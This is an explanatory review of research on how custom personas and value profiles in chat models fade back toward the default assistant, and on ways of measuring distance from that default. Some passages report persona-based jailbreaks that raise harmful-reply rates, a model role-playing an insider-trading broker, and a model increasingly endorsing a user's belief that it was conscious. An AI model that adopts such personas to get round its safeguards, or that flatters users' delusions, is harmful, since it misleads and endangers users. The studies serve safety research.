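# How fast custom value profiles fade back to the default assistant, by their distance from it

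## What a custom profile is and what it can fall back to

A large language model is first trained to predict the next fragment of a text. It has no settled character yet, and will continue a physics lecture or a quarrel between pirates, depending on the text it is given. Developers then turn it into the assistant people meet in a chat window through a second phase called post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods as fine-tuning on selected conversations, reinforcement learning from a reward model trained on human feedback, and training against a written specification. The result is the default assistant, the helpful, polite and rather cautious character a model shows when nobody has asked for another one.

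That character includes more than tone. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) counts a model's apparent values, beliefs and ethics as part of it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does the same for the models behind ChatGPT.

Both companies also expect customers to change the character. Anthropic defines default behaviour as how Claude behaves "absent other instructions" and allows operators, the businesses that build products on the model, to give it a persona, meaning any assigned character, role or set of traits. The usual place for this is the system prompt, a block of text that the operator puts ahead of the conversation and that the user may never see. (OpenAI reserves "system message" for its own text and calls the customer's text a developer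 message; the term system prompt commonly covers both.)

A custom value profile is a persona defined by values, priorities or manners. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Its prompt tells the model that it is a person with a certain value profile, then lists entries such as "strongly values pleasure and self-gratification" and "weakly rejects independence in thinking, creating, and exploring". Many profiles in real use are shorter and vaguer, often a single line about manner.

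A custom profile is supposed to hold until someone changes it. The *Model Spec* lists three reasons an instruction stops applying: it conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction, a later message of the same rank replaces it, or it looks like a mistake. The length of the conversation is not one of these reasons, so when a profile fades although nobody has overridden it, the model is not behaving as its designers intended.

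### Six profiles and the claim about them

Six examples, with invented instructions, cover the range.

| Profile | An instruction of this kind | What the claim predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer | Be more affectionate and encouraging than usual. | Lasts |
| More formal | Write in the register of a business letter. | Lasts |
| Blunt | Say what is wrong and do not soften it. | Fades faster |
| Contrarian | Argue against whatever the user believes. | Fades faster |
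| Opposed values | Put your own gain ahead of other people's welfare. | Fades faster |
| Non-assistant role | You are a ship's captain in 1720 and have never heard of computers. | Fades faster |

The claim under test is that profiles close to the default assistant character last through a long conversation, while distant ones fade faster. The claim is appealing because, if post-training pulls a model towards one character, that pull should do little to change a profile already close to that character.

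Some evidence supports this ordering. OpenAI describes its default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, so the warmer profile strengthens a quality the default already has. Lu and colleagues compared the internal activity of three models in their default state with their activity under hundreds of assigned roles and traits. Traits such as calm, methodical, diplomatic and supportive were close to the default, while flippant, sarcastic and irreverent were far from it, as was the pirate role.

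The labels "near" and "far" are still provisional. The traits closest to the default differed between models, with Llama 3.3 70B leaning towards patient and diplomatic and Gemma 2 27B towards calm and methodical. The formal profile may be further from the default than it sounds. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) includes a description of an impersonal, professional assistant that drops greetings, compliments, small talk and moralising, which removes a good part of the default along with the chattiness. The default itself is not sharply defined either. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) relays an argument that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in with patterns from its training text.

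### Initial shortfall, erosion and regression

Suppose a user asks for bluntness and notices at turn 40 that the replies are as polite as the default assistant's. The model may never have become blunt, or it may have been blunt for twenty turns and then stopped. We can't distinguish these two failures by measuring only at turn 40.

The initial shortfall is the part of the requested profile that is missing from the first reply. Kim and colleagues show how large it can be for opposed values. They told ten models to reject the well-being of people close to them, then asked whether the models would give money to charity or keep it for a luxury. GPT-4.1 and Grok-4 kept the money. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to play the part. Phi-4 proposed splitting the money, and Qwen3-32B donated it, with a muddled explanation about acting against the interests of its loved ones. Across their wider tests, refusals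 rose as the target became more negative and peaked at the strongest rejection of a value. All of these results come from single replies, before the profile could fade over a conversation.

Erosion is loss after the first reply. *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that the effect of system prompts can erode within eight rounds of conversation. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on steering models towards a chosen concept, reports that when the instruction appeared once, in the first user message, the concept score had fallen by turn 10 to about the level of a model with no instruction. That experiment tested single concepts, so it leaves open whether a value profile behaves the same way.

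The *Model Spec* explains that ChatGPT truncates a conversation when it grows longer than the model can process. Truncation can remove a profile typed into an early message from the text the model receives, so it needs to be ruled out before the loss of a profile is called erosion.

Regression is a form of erosion in which the profile weakens and the replies move towards those the same model would give with no profile. Profiles can also erode in other ways. For example, a blunt persona might pick up the user's chatty style, or a repetitive mannerism that belongs to neither the profile nor the default. A bluntness score would fall in all of these cases, so to establish regression, a study has to compare the fading persona with the unprofiled model itself. *Persistent Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison and reported that fading personas came to resemble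 the unprofiled model.

Researchers use "persona drift" in two senses. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines it as progressive divergence from the assigned role, whatever the model moves toward. Lu and colleagues use it for a model slipping away from its assistant character into something stranger. A model that stops playing a ship's captain and becomes a helpful assistant again has drifted in the first sense but done the reverse in the second. It is therefore best to use "drift" as a neutral word for any change of expressed character over a conversation.

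### How to measure what a profile has lost

Take any score that registers the profile, such as a judge's rating of bluntness. Ask the profiled model and an unprofiled copy the same things, and score both at every turn. The gap at turn t is

g(t) = profiled score at turn t − baseline score at turn t

and the share of it that has disappeared since the first reply is

fraction lost = 1 − g(t) / g(start).

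A fraction of 0 means the profile is as strong as it was in the first reply, and 1 means the profiled model now scores the same as the baseline. Values above 1 mean it has gone past the baseline, and negative values mean the profile has grown stronger. The formula starts from the first reply, not the request, so it leaves out any initial shortfall. If a user asked for a score of 30, got 20 and ended at 15, the erosion is a quarter of what the model first delivered, although the final score is half of what the user requested.

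The baseline has to come from the same turn, since the default assistant does not stand still either. *ContextEcho* (2026) tracked 23 models from 10 organisations through long coding sessions and found shifts in the assistant persona that varied widely between models. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, provide numbers that show what goes wrong without this comparison. They instructed Qwen3-14B to favour self-direction over security while a second model, playing the user, argued for security. They then estimated the balance between the two values from the assistant's internal activity. Over ten turns the balance fell by 1.96 points, which looks like a collapse of the profile. With the same pressure from the user and no profile at all, it fell by 1.18. On a same-turn comparison only about 0.78 points of the fall belong to the profile. (The simulated user reacts to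 what the assistant writes, so the two conversations were not word for word the same, and the subtraction is approximate.)

In an invented example with the baseline fixed at 0 for simplicity, a far profile falls from 20 to 15 and a near one falls from 4 to 3.

| | Gap at the start | Gap later | Points lost | Fraction lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far profile | 20 | 15 | 5 | 25% |
| Near profile | 4 | 3 | 1 | 25% |

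The far profile has lost five times as many points as the near one, but both have lost the same proportion, a quarter. The far profile therefore faded faster in points but at the same rate proportionally, and it is not always clear which measure a study uses.

The absolute version of the claim, that more distant profiles lose more points, is easy to satisfy. If every profile keeps the same share r of its gap from one turn to the next, then g(t) = g(1) · r^(t−1), and the points lost by turn t are g(1) · (1 − r^(t−1)). A profile with a larger starting gap therefore loses more points, but the fraction lost, 1 − r^(t−1), is the same for every profile. Most people who make the claim seem to mean that distance makes a profile more fragile, and only a finding that r is smaller for distant profiles would show that.

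Points are still worth reporting, because someone who has set up a ship's captain profile will notice a drop of five points more readily than a drop of one. But measuring in points can also count against the claim. If both profiles lose a quarter of their gap every ten turns and a reader can detect only differences of two points or more, the near profile fades first, since the reader can't tell it from the default after about 24 turns, compared with about 80 for the far one.

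Near profiles are also harder to measure. If the later scores in the example could be off by one point either way, the far profile has lost between 20% and 30%, while the near one has lost between 0% and 50%. A near profile can easily appear steady in a study whose measurements are too coarse to detect the change.

### What has been tested

Literature searches up to October 2026 found no experiment that tests all six profiles over the same long conversation. The evidence comes from studies that used different models, scores and conversation lengths, and much of it concerns personality traits or fictional characters. A result about how extraverted a model sounds may not carry over to what the model treats as important.

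Kim and colleagues ran one of the two studies that come closest to testing values themselves. They told two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, either to value benevolence strongly or to reject it strongly. They gave this instruction only in the first turn, then asked 100 questions in shuffled order, repeating each condition 50 times. The effect of both instructions faded towards a neutral score, and the rejection of benevolence faded slightly faster. If the default assistant is benevolent, as one would expect, this fits the claim that profiles further from the default fade faster. But the experiment covers only one value, and Kim and colleagues describe no run without a profile, so the default may not score neutral on their scale. If it scores above neutral, a model that was told to be very benevolent and ends at neutral has moved past its default rather than returned to it.

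Liscio and colleagues did run a comparison without a profile, using three models, ten scenarios and ten-turn conversations. Without a profile, the models tended to favour universalism (roughly, concern for everyone's welfare) over power, and self-direction over security, though the first preference was weak in two of the three. When the instruction and the simulated user supported opposing values, the value the model already favoured came out ahead on average in 39 of 48 cases, whether the instruction or the user supported it. Prompts that opposed the model's existing preference often worked at first and then lost their effect, even when the user agreed with them. Llama-3.1-8B, told to favour power, moved towards it for three or four turns but favoured universalism again by turn 7. Qwen3-14B was an exception on self-direction and security, where it did not revert under any steering method.

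This is the better of the two pieces of evidence for the claim, but it still falls short of testing it. Security and power are respectable human values, so the instructions were milder than the opposed-values profile in the table above. The score comes from a probe, a simple statistical tool for reading the model's internal activity. Liscio and colleagues rate the probe as moderately accurate and did not check it against human judgement. Each trade-off also has only two poles, so the design can show that it matters which side of the default a profile falls on, but not whether the fraction lost rises with distance. That would require a series of profiles at increasing distances from the default.

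## How distance from the default assistant is measured

To test the claim, researchers have to order profiles by their distance from the default assistant. They can give the model a questionnaire, measure its internal activity, compare the probabilities it assigns to words, or use their own judgment to decide which profiles are far away. A profile can be close to the default by one method and distant by another.

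### Questionnaires

The most familiar method is to score a questionnaire against the no-profile baseline and treat the gap as the distance. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did this with the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They assigned eight fictional characters to seven models and interviewed them, and a separate judge model rated the answers from 1 to 5 on each trait. For one character the calculation amounts to

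distance = average over the five traits of |profile score − baseline score| / 4

Dividing by 4, the widest possible difference on a five-point scale, keeps the result between 0 and 1.

They also compared the models' scores with reference scores for the characters themselves. The difference between the reference scores and the baseline measures how far the requested character is from the default, and the difference between the model's scores and the baseline measures how far the model moved. A model that plays the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt weakly will score close to its default even though the character is far from it. A study that ranks profiles by the model's own scores can therefore count a distant profile as near because the model didn't adopt it.

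Averaging across traits can hide a large difference on one of them. A character who matches the default on four traits but is three points less agreeable gets a distance of 0.15. A character who differs by one point on every trait gets 0.25, though most people would call the first character stranger.

The Big Five also cover values only partly. The judge's instructions include altruism under agreeableness and a readiness to question tradition under openness, but they would not distinguish a profile that puts loyalty above freedom from one that does the reverse. Applying the same arithmetic to value profiles requires a values questionnaire. The result also depends on the judge model. One of the researchers rated 250 responses by hand, across all the tasks in the study, and their agreement with the judge was 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

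### What a model reports and what observers see

A questionnaire can also produce two different distances for the same profile, depending on who fills it in. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to be an adult with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) traits, or gave them no such instruction. Each model then described a typical workday over 18 turns to a partner who asked only neutral follow-up questions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a 12-item self-report scored from 0 to 36, and three rater models used the matching observer form to score what it had written.

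At turn 6 the averages were as follows. The distances are simple subtractions from the default row.

| Profile | Self-report | Distance from default | Observer rating | Distance from default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 14.9 | – | 1.38 | – |
| Low ADHD | 0.76 | 14.1 | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| Moderate ADHD | 16.8 | 1.9 | 13.2 | 11.8 |
| High ADHD | 28.2 | 13.3 | 17.5 | 16.1 |

On self-report the moderate profile is almost identical to the default and the low profile is the most distant of the three. On observer ratings the low profile is the nearest. If distant profiles fade faster, the self-reports predict that the low profile will fade first and the observer ratings predict that it will last longest. (Over the 18 turns the observers saw the moderate and high profiles weaken, while self-reports hardly moved.)

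Part of the disagreement probably comes from how an unprompted model answers questions about itself. It has no workday and no belongings to lose, yet its self-report scores near the middle of the scale, while raters who read its account of a day find almost no symptoms. The observer form also can't go below zero, so with the default at 1.38, even the calmest and most organised character can score at most 1.38 points below it. Any profile that scores below the default will therefore look close to it on that form.

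The averages also hide differences between models. In a companion experiment with single replies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported more ADHD traits with no profile (17.9) than when told to have moderate ones (15.7), so the moderate profile lowered its score, although the name suggests an increase. DeepSeek V3.2 had no steady default to measure from, since its scores with no profile ranged from 0 to 17 over 50 runs.

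The choice of rater also changes the distances. Averaged over the long conversations, the high profile was 16.9 points from the default according to Gemini 3 Pro, 15.5 according to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.7 according to GPT 5.1. To check the raters, five psychologists scored 20 workday narratives, and their average scores agreed closely with the models' (0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). But only two of those narratives came from models without a profile, so there is little human evidence about how the default should be scored. Observer ratings are still the better guide to the fading users experience, because users read the replies and never see the questionnaire.

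### Position on the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues measured distance using a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each of its layers holds for every token (a word or part of one) as it writes. The average of those numbers over a reply differs according to the character the model is playing. Researchers can read activations only in models whose internals are available, and Lu and colleagues used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

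Lu and colleagues first drew up a list of 275 roles, from gamer to oracle to hive, with the help of Claude Sonnet 4. Each role had five system prompts, and under each prompt the model answered the same 240 questions, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", for a total of 1,200 replies per role. A judge model then classified each reply by whether the model fully played the role, partly played it while still presenting itself as an AI, or did not play it at all. Lu and colleagues discarded the replies that did not play the role. They averaged the activations separately over the full and partial performances to get role vectors, and required at least ten replies for each vector.

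They collected default activations in the same way, with 1,200 replies to the same questions. Some of these had no system prompt, and others had a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". The axis is then a subtraction:

Assistant Axis = mean default activation − mean of the fully role-playing vectors

A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto this direction, or how far they extend along it. A profile's distance is the default's position minus the profile's.

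The subtraction would produce a direction for any data, so Lu and colleagues checked the result with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the leading direction among the roles ran from fantastical characters to roles resembling an assistant, and the order of roles along it was very similar across models (correlations above 0.92). The default activation lay 3% of the way in from one end of the range on this direction, compared with 27% to 50% on the next nine. The Assistant Axis and the leading direction are similar but not identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model (1 would mean the same direction, 0 unrelated ones).

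Roles at the assistant end of the leading direction include generalist, consultant and analyst, while those at the other end include hermit, pilgrim, actor, ghost, whale and eldritch being. Lu and colleagues found the traits transparent, grounded and flexible at the assistant end of the axis itself, and enigmatic, subversive and dramatic at the far end.

Judging by these lists, the axis seems to be more sensitive to how theatrical or strange a persona is than to how bad its values are. A ship's captain from 1720 would probably be far from the assistant, but a sober financial adviser who puts personal gain first might not. Lu and colleagues found that the angel and the demon are about equally far from the assistant, although the demon led to more harmful replies.

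Bluntness is another quality the axis could miss. In Qwen, the third-largest direction of variation appears to run from empathetic roles such as caregiver and counsellor to blunt ones such as hacker and spy, though Lu and colleagues mark that interpretation with a question mark. If it is right, a model could become much blunter while hardly moving along the axis.

Even within this one study, which role is most distant depends on how distance is calculated. Lu and colleagues also compared each whole role vector with the default activation. By this measure, the least similar roles for Llama were procrastinator, fool, hoarder, narcissist and zealot. The roles at the far end of Llama's leading direction were ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan and bard.

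The role vectors come only from replies in which the model took up the role, so the distances also leave out most of the initial shortfall. They describe how the model's activity changes when it takes up the role. A role the model usually refuses can still be given a distance based on a few successful replies.

### Pushing a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues next tested whether position on the axis affects behaviour or is only correlated with it. They steered the model by adding a multiple of the axis to its activations while it wrote. They chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer, and asked questions like "Who are you?"

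Without steering, Qwen in the debugger role said it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the assistant end, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. All three models adopted other identities more often when steered in this direction. Qwen tended to invent human identities, Gemma tended toward nonhuman ones, and Llama adopted both equally often. Stronger steering often produced a mystical, poetic style, whatever the assigned role.

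Steering the models towards the assistant significantly reduced their harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that assign a character likely to agree to harmful requests. Steering them away from the assistant increased harmful replies slightly. Without steering, the models gave harmful replies to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions came without the character.

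Much of the axis seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues tested it on the base versions of two models, which had learned only to continue text, using openings such as "My job is to". When the models were steered towards the assistant end, their completions more often described the speaker as a therapist, consultant or similar helper, and less often as having a religious purpose. Part of the default assistant's character may therefore come from helpful people in the training text.

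The steering results are good evidence that the axis affects whether a model keeps its assistant identity. They don't show that a model returns to the assistant end by itself as a conversation goes on, because the researchers moved the activations directly.

### Conversations that move the default

In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues let the three models talk as the default assistant, with no system prompt or assigned role. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. The conversations lasted up to 15 turns and covered coding, writing, therapy-like situations, and philosophical discussion of AI. Each pairing of a model with a simulated user had 100 conversations per subject.

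The models stayed within the usual assistant range during coding and writing. In the therapy and philosophy conversations, all three models moved well away from it with all three simulated users. This is another reason to take the baseline from the same turn, since a warm profile's distance from the default's coding replies could change when the user is talking about grief.

To find out what caused the movement, Lu and colleagues tried to predict it from the user's messages. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model close to the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, questions about what it is like to be an AI and requests to write in a particular voice moved it away. Lu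 and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before, although each message also depends on the conversation so far.

The stability seen in coding conversations may not hold in longer ones. In the long coding sessions of *ContextEcho*, 17 of the 23 models had drift scores of at least 0.30. Scores ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B, which moved slightly in the opposite direction, to 1.00 for Kimi K2.6. The models drifted mainly in their register and in how they presented their identity. Both results can be correct, since Lu and colleagues looked at activations over at most 15 turns.

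Some of the movement was harmful. In one conversation Qwen grew increasingly supportive of a user's belief that the AI was becoming conscious, even after the user mentioned worried relatives. Lu and colleagues developed activation capping to prevent this kind of change. It sets a minimum position on the axis and intervenes only when the model falls below it:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the current position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10 and the position is 12, the formula changes nothing, because the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0. If the position is 7, the formula adds 3v, which raises the position to 10.

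The researchers set the minimum at the 25th percentile of positions across their recorded replies, which was close to the default assistant's average, and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Qwen also gave more measured replies to the user who believed it was conscious. An operator who wants a distant profile might find the minimum inconvenient, since it would limit that profile too.

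### Whether the axis study tested how long roles last

Lu and colleagues did not test how long assigned roles last at different distances. Their closest experiment used all 275 roles, but only for two turns. The model received a role and an unrelated question in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The farther the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The experiment measured harm, not whether the model was still playing the role.

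In a longer conversation, the first message told Qwen to act as an information broker who arranges insider trading, and its activations moved far from the assistant end. They moved farther when the user asked about the broker's background. They moved back when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and after several of these they were in the assistant range again. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

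The role seems to fade here, which fits the finding that practical questions keep a model near its default. But the questions changed as the conversation grew longer, so the fading could be due to the length, the subject, or both. There is also no role closer to the default for comparison. A direct test would take roles from several points on the axis and ask them all the same questions over a long conversation.

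### Differences in word probabilities

At every step a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A third way to measure distance is to run the same text through the model twice, once with the profile in the prompt and once without it, and see how far the probabilities differ. A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = sum over tokens w of P(w) · ln(P(w) / Q(w))

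where P is the probability with the profile and Q the probability without it. D is 0 if the profile changes nothing, and it grows when the profile makes likely what the default would almost never write. Averaging D over the tokens of the profiled model's replies gives a distance for the whole profile. (Contrastive decoding uses the same pair of probabilities to strengthen a profile while the model writes.)

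This method needs no questionnaire, judge or list of traits, but it needs access to the probabilities, which commercial services often restrict. Its more serious weakness is that it counts every token equally, whether or not the token matters.

In an invented example, a model has to say whether it would keep a sum of money or donate it. With a selfish profile it writes "keep" with probability 0.95, and by default with probability 0.02. If "donate" takes up the remaining probability in both cases, D at that word is about 3.5. Once "keep" is in the text, even the unprofiled model will tend to continue with reasons for keeping the money, because both versions receive the same preceding words. If the rest of a 200-token reply hardly differs, the average D is about 0.02. A formal profile that changes each word only a little, with D at 0.1 throughout, would measure more than five times as far from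 the default as the selfish profile.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a rougher version of this method that needs only the finished text. A pattern-mining tool searched for words and combinations of words that distinguish replies with a persona from replies without one. For Gaston, the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, it found "Magnificent" and the pair "Gaston" and "fights". Replies without a persona had patterns such as "As", "an" and "AI". Counting these patterns shows which set of replies a new reply resembles, but like the previous method, it captures vocabulary more than decisions.

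A text-based score can also measure distance from a persona's original answers instead of from the default assistant. *SPASM* (2026), a paper on simulating conversations between people with assigned personas, asks a persona the same questions before and during a conversation. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how far the current answer is from the original one. A persona that returned to the default could therefore receive the same score as one that became an exaggerated version of itself.

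### Labels, and the case of HAL 9000

Researchers can also sort the profiles into categories themselves instead of calculating a distance. For example, they might label an instruction congruous or incongruous with the model's usual manner, or call a character moral or villainous. They can assign these labels before the model writes anything, so a first reply that only weakly expresses a distant profile can't make it look close to the default. But the labels don't measure how far each profile is from the default, so even if villains fade faster than heroes, researchers can't tell whether worse villains fade faster than milder ones. The labels also depend on which difference the researcher considers important.

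A character's distance from the default assistant can depend on whether a researcher sorts characters by what they are or by their values. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is one of the eight characters that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used. It is an artificial system that answers questions and carries out tasks for its crew in a calm, courteous voice. Those traits would make it near under the first method, since they bring it closer to the default assistant than almost any other character in fiction. But a researcher who sorts by values would label HAL far, because it kills most of the crew when they threaten its mission.

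The numerical measures could have the same problem. HAL might match the default on conscientiousness and emotional stability but differ sharply on agreeableness, and averaging the Big Five would make that difference look small. Its word probabilities could stay close to the default's for pages of polite conversation, then diverge when it refuses to open a door. On the Assistant Axis, HAL might fall near the analysts because of its composure, or among the dramatic and subversive characters because of its menace.

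The experiment's standard instructions also fit HAL badly. All eight characters had the same template, which included the line "Do not reveal that you are an AI", and the judge lowered the consistency score when a reply mentioned being a language model. A vampire character that admits to being an AI has clearly returned to the default, but HAL is an AI in the story, so the same admission could be part of the performance.

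Unlike HAL, an honest ship's captain from 1720 would speak and understand the world very differently from the assistant, but might have much the same ideas about right and wrong. Following both characters through the same long conversation would help to separate the two kinds of distance. If the captain faded first, the difference in role and manner would be the better predictor of fading. If HAL's ruthlessness disappeared first, the better predictor would be the difference in values. Luz de Araujo and colleagues average the eight characters together in their main results, so those figures do not show whether HAL faded differently from the rest.

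## Whether fading profiles return to the default

A pull towards the default assistant can explain fading only if fading profiles move towards that default. The fidelity score measures how well a model keeps to its profile, so a falling score doesn't show whether the model is becoming more like the default or changing in some other way.

### What a distance from the first answers can show

The drift score in *SPASM* has this limitation. It compares a persona's current answers about its concerns, emotions and motivations with those it gave before the conversation:

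drift at turn t = 1 − cos(first answer, answer at turn t)

The cosine depends on the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way, which gives a drift of 0, and 0 when they are at right angles, which gives a drift of 1.

An invented example in two dimensions (real embeddings have hundreds or more) shows what the score doesn't measure. Suppose the captain's first answer and the default assistant's answer are 60 degrees apart.

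| The captain's later answer | Drift from the first answer | Similarity to the default's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0.50 |
| 30° towards the default | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 30° away from the default | 0.13 | 0 |

The two captains who changed have the same drift score, and only the last column distinguishes them. To fill in that column, researchers need the unprofiled model's answers at the same turn.

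Even then, a rise in similarity does not by itself establish regression, because the default may have moved instead of the profiled model. If the captain's answer stays where it was and the default's answer turns 30 degrees towards it, the similarity also rises to 0.87. A study has to show that the gap closed because the profiled model moved.

*SPASM* separately measures one other outcome, echoing, in which a model abandons its own role and takes on its partner's. In its experiments, one model plays a client with a problem and another plays a responder, such as a listener or an adviser. With the conversation history in its usual format, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of the conversations they read, depending on the pair of models. The rate was highest when GPT-4o-mini talked to itself.

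The team then changed the format so that each model saw every earlier message labelled as its own or its partner's. The annotators found no echoing in the new conversations. Drift scores also fell slightly (by 0.042 for GPT-4o-mini's answers about emotion). The models and personas stayed the same, so some of the original drift must have come from how the history was formatted.

Echoing the partner and regressing to the default could still be the same change in this experiment. The responder is a helpful adviser, so a distressed client who starts giving advice has both copied its partner and become more like the default assistant. Answers from a model with no profile in the client's place would help separate the two.

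### Eight characters over a hundred rounds

Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared fading characters with unprofiled models. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and small and large versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron. Besides Gaston, Lestat and HAL 9000, the models played the office manager Michael Scott, the socialite Blair Waldorf, the pregnant teenager Juno MacGuff, the witch Mary Sibley and a politically shrewd Queen Catherine. The character's description stayed in the system prompt throughout.

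Each model held two kinds of conversation as each character, both lasting over 100 rounds. The persona-directed conversations were interviews, with questions such as "Where did you grow up, and how has that shaped who you are today?" The goal-oriented conversations used requests that real people had sent to chatbots, for things like a shortbread recipe or a travel plan for Lyon. A copy of each model without a profile held the same conversations. Every conversation took place twice, with the questions in a different order each time.

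Asking hundreds of test questions in the middle of a conversation would have changed its course, so the researchers cut each finished conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full length, and asked every test question separately at each point. A character thus answered the same question at round 0 and again after 102 rounds, and neither answer could affect the other. This avoids a problem with the information broker in the Assistant Axis study, where the questions changed as the conversation grew. Truncation can't explain the results either, because even the longest conversations fitted within every model's context window.

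The characters faded in both interviews and task conversations, but much sooner when the user asked for help with tasks. A judge model rated each reply for knowledge of the character, style and staying in role. In task conversations, the ratings were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered, while in interviews they became significantly worse only in the last rounds.

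As the history grew, the characters' Big Five personality scores moved away from their reference scores and towards those of the unprofiled model. Both changes were statistically significant, and together they are good evidence that the characters were regressing towards the default.

The characters were mostly about as far from their reference scores after task conversations as after interviews, but task conversations left them significantly closer to the unprofiled model. A fidelity score would not have shown this difference between the two settings.

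Vocabulary changed in the same direction. Words and word combinations that had marked a character's replies at round 0 became rarer, and those typical of unprofiled replies became more common. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues reran their pattern-mining tool on replies given after the full conversations, they found 41.27% fewer patterns that distinguished the characters from the baseline than at the start (95% confidence interval 36.50–45.73%).

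This figure counts each distinguishing pattern once, whether it appears in ten replies or a hundred, so it doesn't measure the fraction lost. It does show that the return was incomplete, because after more than 100 rounds the tool could still find almost 59% as many differences as before.

### Refusals, and a gap that closed from the other side

The researchers tested refusals with 450 requests, some harmful and others that only sound harmful, such as "How do I kill a python script?" At round 0, the characters were more willing than the unprofiled baseline models to answer the harmful requests. They refused more of them as the conversation went on, until their refusal rates matched or exceeded the baseline. Gemma 3 27B, for example, first answered in Lestat's voice when asked about killing someone painfully, but after 102 rounds of interview it refused outright.

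This measure is the judge's most reliable, with an agreement with a human's verdicts of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The judge's personality scores matched the human's exactly in only 62% of cases, but were within one point in 88%.

Responses to harmless requests fit a return to the default less well. From the beginning, the characters refused more of these requests than the baseline did. They came to refuse fewer over task conversations, as expected if they were returning to the default, but more over interviews. For example, Gemma 3 27B playing Mary Sibley helped stage a massacre for a television show at round 0, but refused after 102 rounds of interviews. At least on these requests, the interviews seem to have made the models more cautious than the default.

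A model can also refuse because the character it is playing would refuse. When someone asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing Juno MacGuff, for Minnie Mouse's home address, it replied that it was not some Disney character's personal assistant. Counting refusals can't distinguish in-character refusals like this one from those that come from the assistant's own caution.

The gap between a character and the baseline can close without the character returning to the default. In one test, models had to follow precise instructions, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. The characters generally did worse than the baseline, but the two converged towards the end of the task conversations. Luz de Araujo and colleagues attribute this to a decline in the baseline's own performance.

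### The effect of model size

Larger models stayed in character better. The researchers compared the first and last rounds in a regression that treated size as three steps: the smaller model of each family, the larger one, and Gemini. Each step up in size was associated with a smaller loss on questions about the character's own history and expertise (coefficient 17.9, 95% confidence interval 12.9 to 23.0). It was also associated with less movement away from the reference personality scores, but this effect was smaller and less certain (−4.6, from −8.6 to −0.7). Even the largest models lost a significant amount.

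Gemini is the only model on the top step, so the regression can't separate the effect of its size from the effects of its other differences. Larger models changed less between the first and last rounds, but their characters also differed less from the baseline in how often they refused. They may have lost fewer points because they started closer to the baseline, in which case the fraction lost could be the same at every size.

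### Whether the more distant characters faded faster

If the claim about distance is right, the characters furthest from the baseline at round 0 should lose the largest share of their gap. Luz de Araujo and colleagues present their results by character as curves averaged over the seven models, with no table of values and no results for individual pairs of model and character. The paper therefore doesn't provide the numbers needed to calculate how much each character lost, in points or as a fraction. But they have released their code and data, so someone could still run the test.

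Measurement error alone could make distant characters seem to fade faster, because the starting distance is also used to calculate the fraction lost. In the invented example below, both characters start at a true distance of 0.30 and fall to 0.24, a loss of 20%. The first measurement is 0.03 too high for one and 0.03 too low for the other.

| | Measured at the start | Measured at the end | Points lost | Fraction lost |
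|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character A | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 27% |
| Character B | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 11% |

Character A looks more distant from the default and seems to fade faster than the other character, although the two are identical. One way to avoid this is to use half of the 44 personality questions to rank the characters by distance and the other half to measure how much they lose. Another is to rank the characters by their reference scores.

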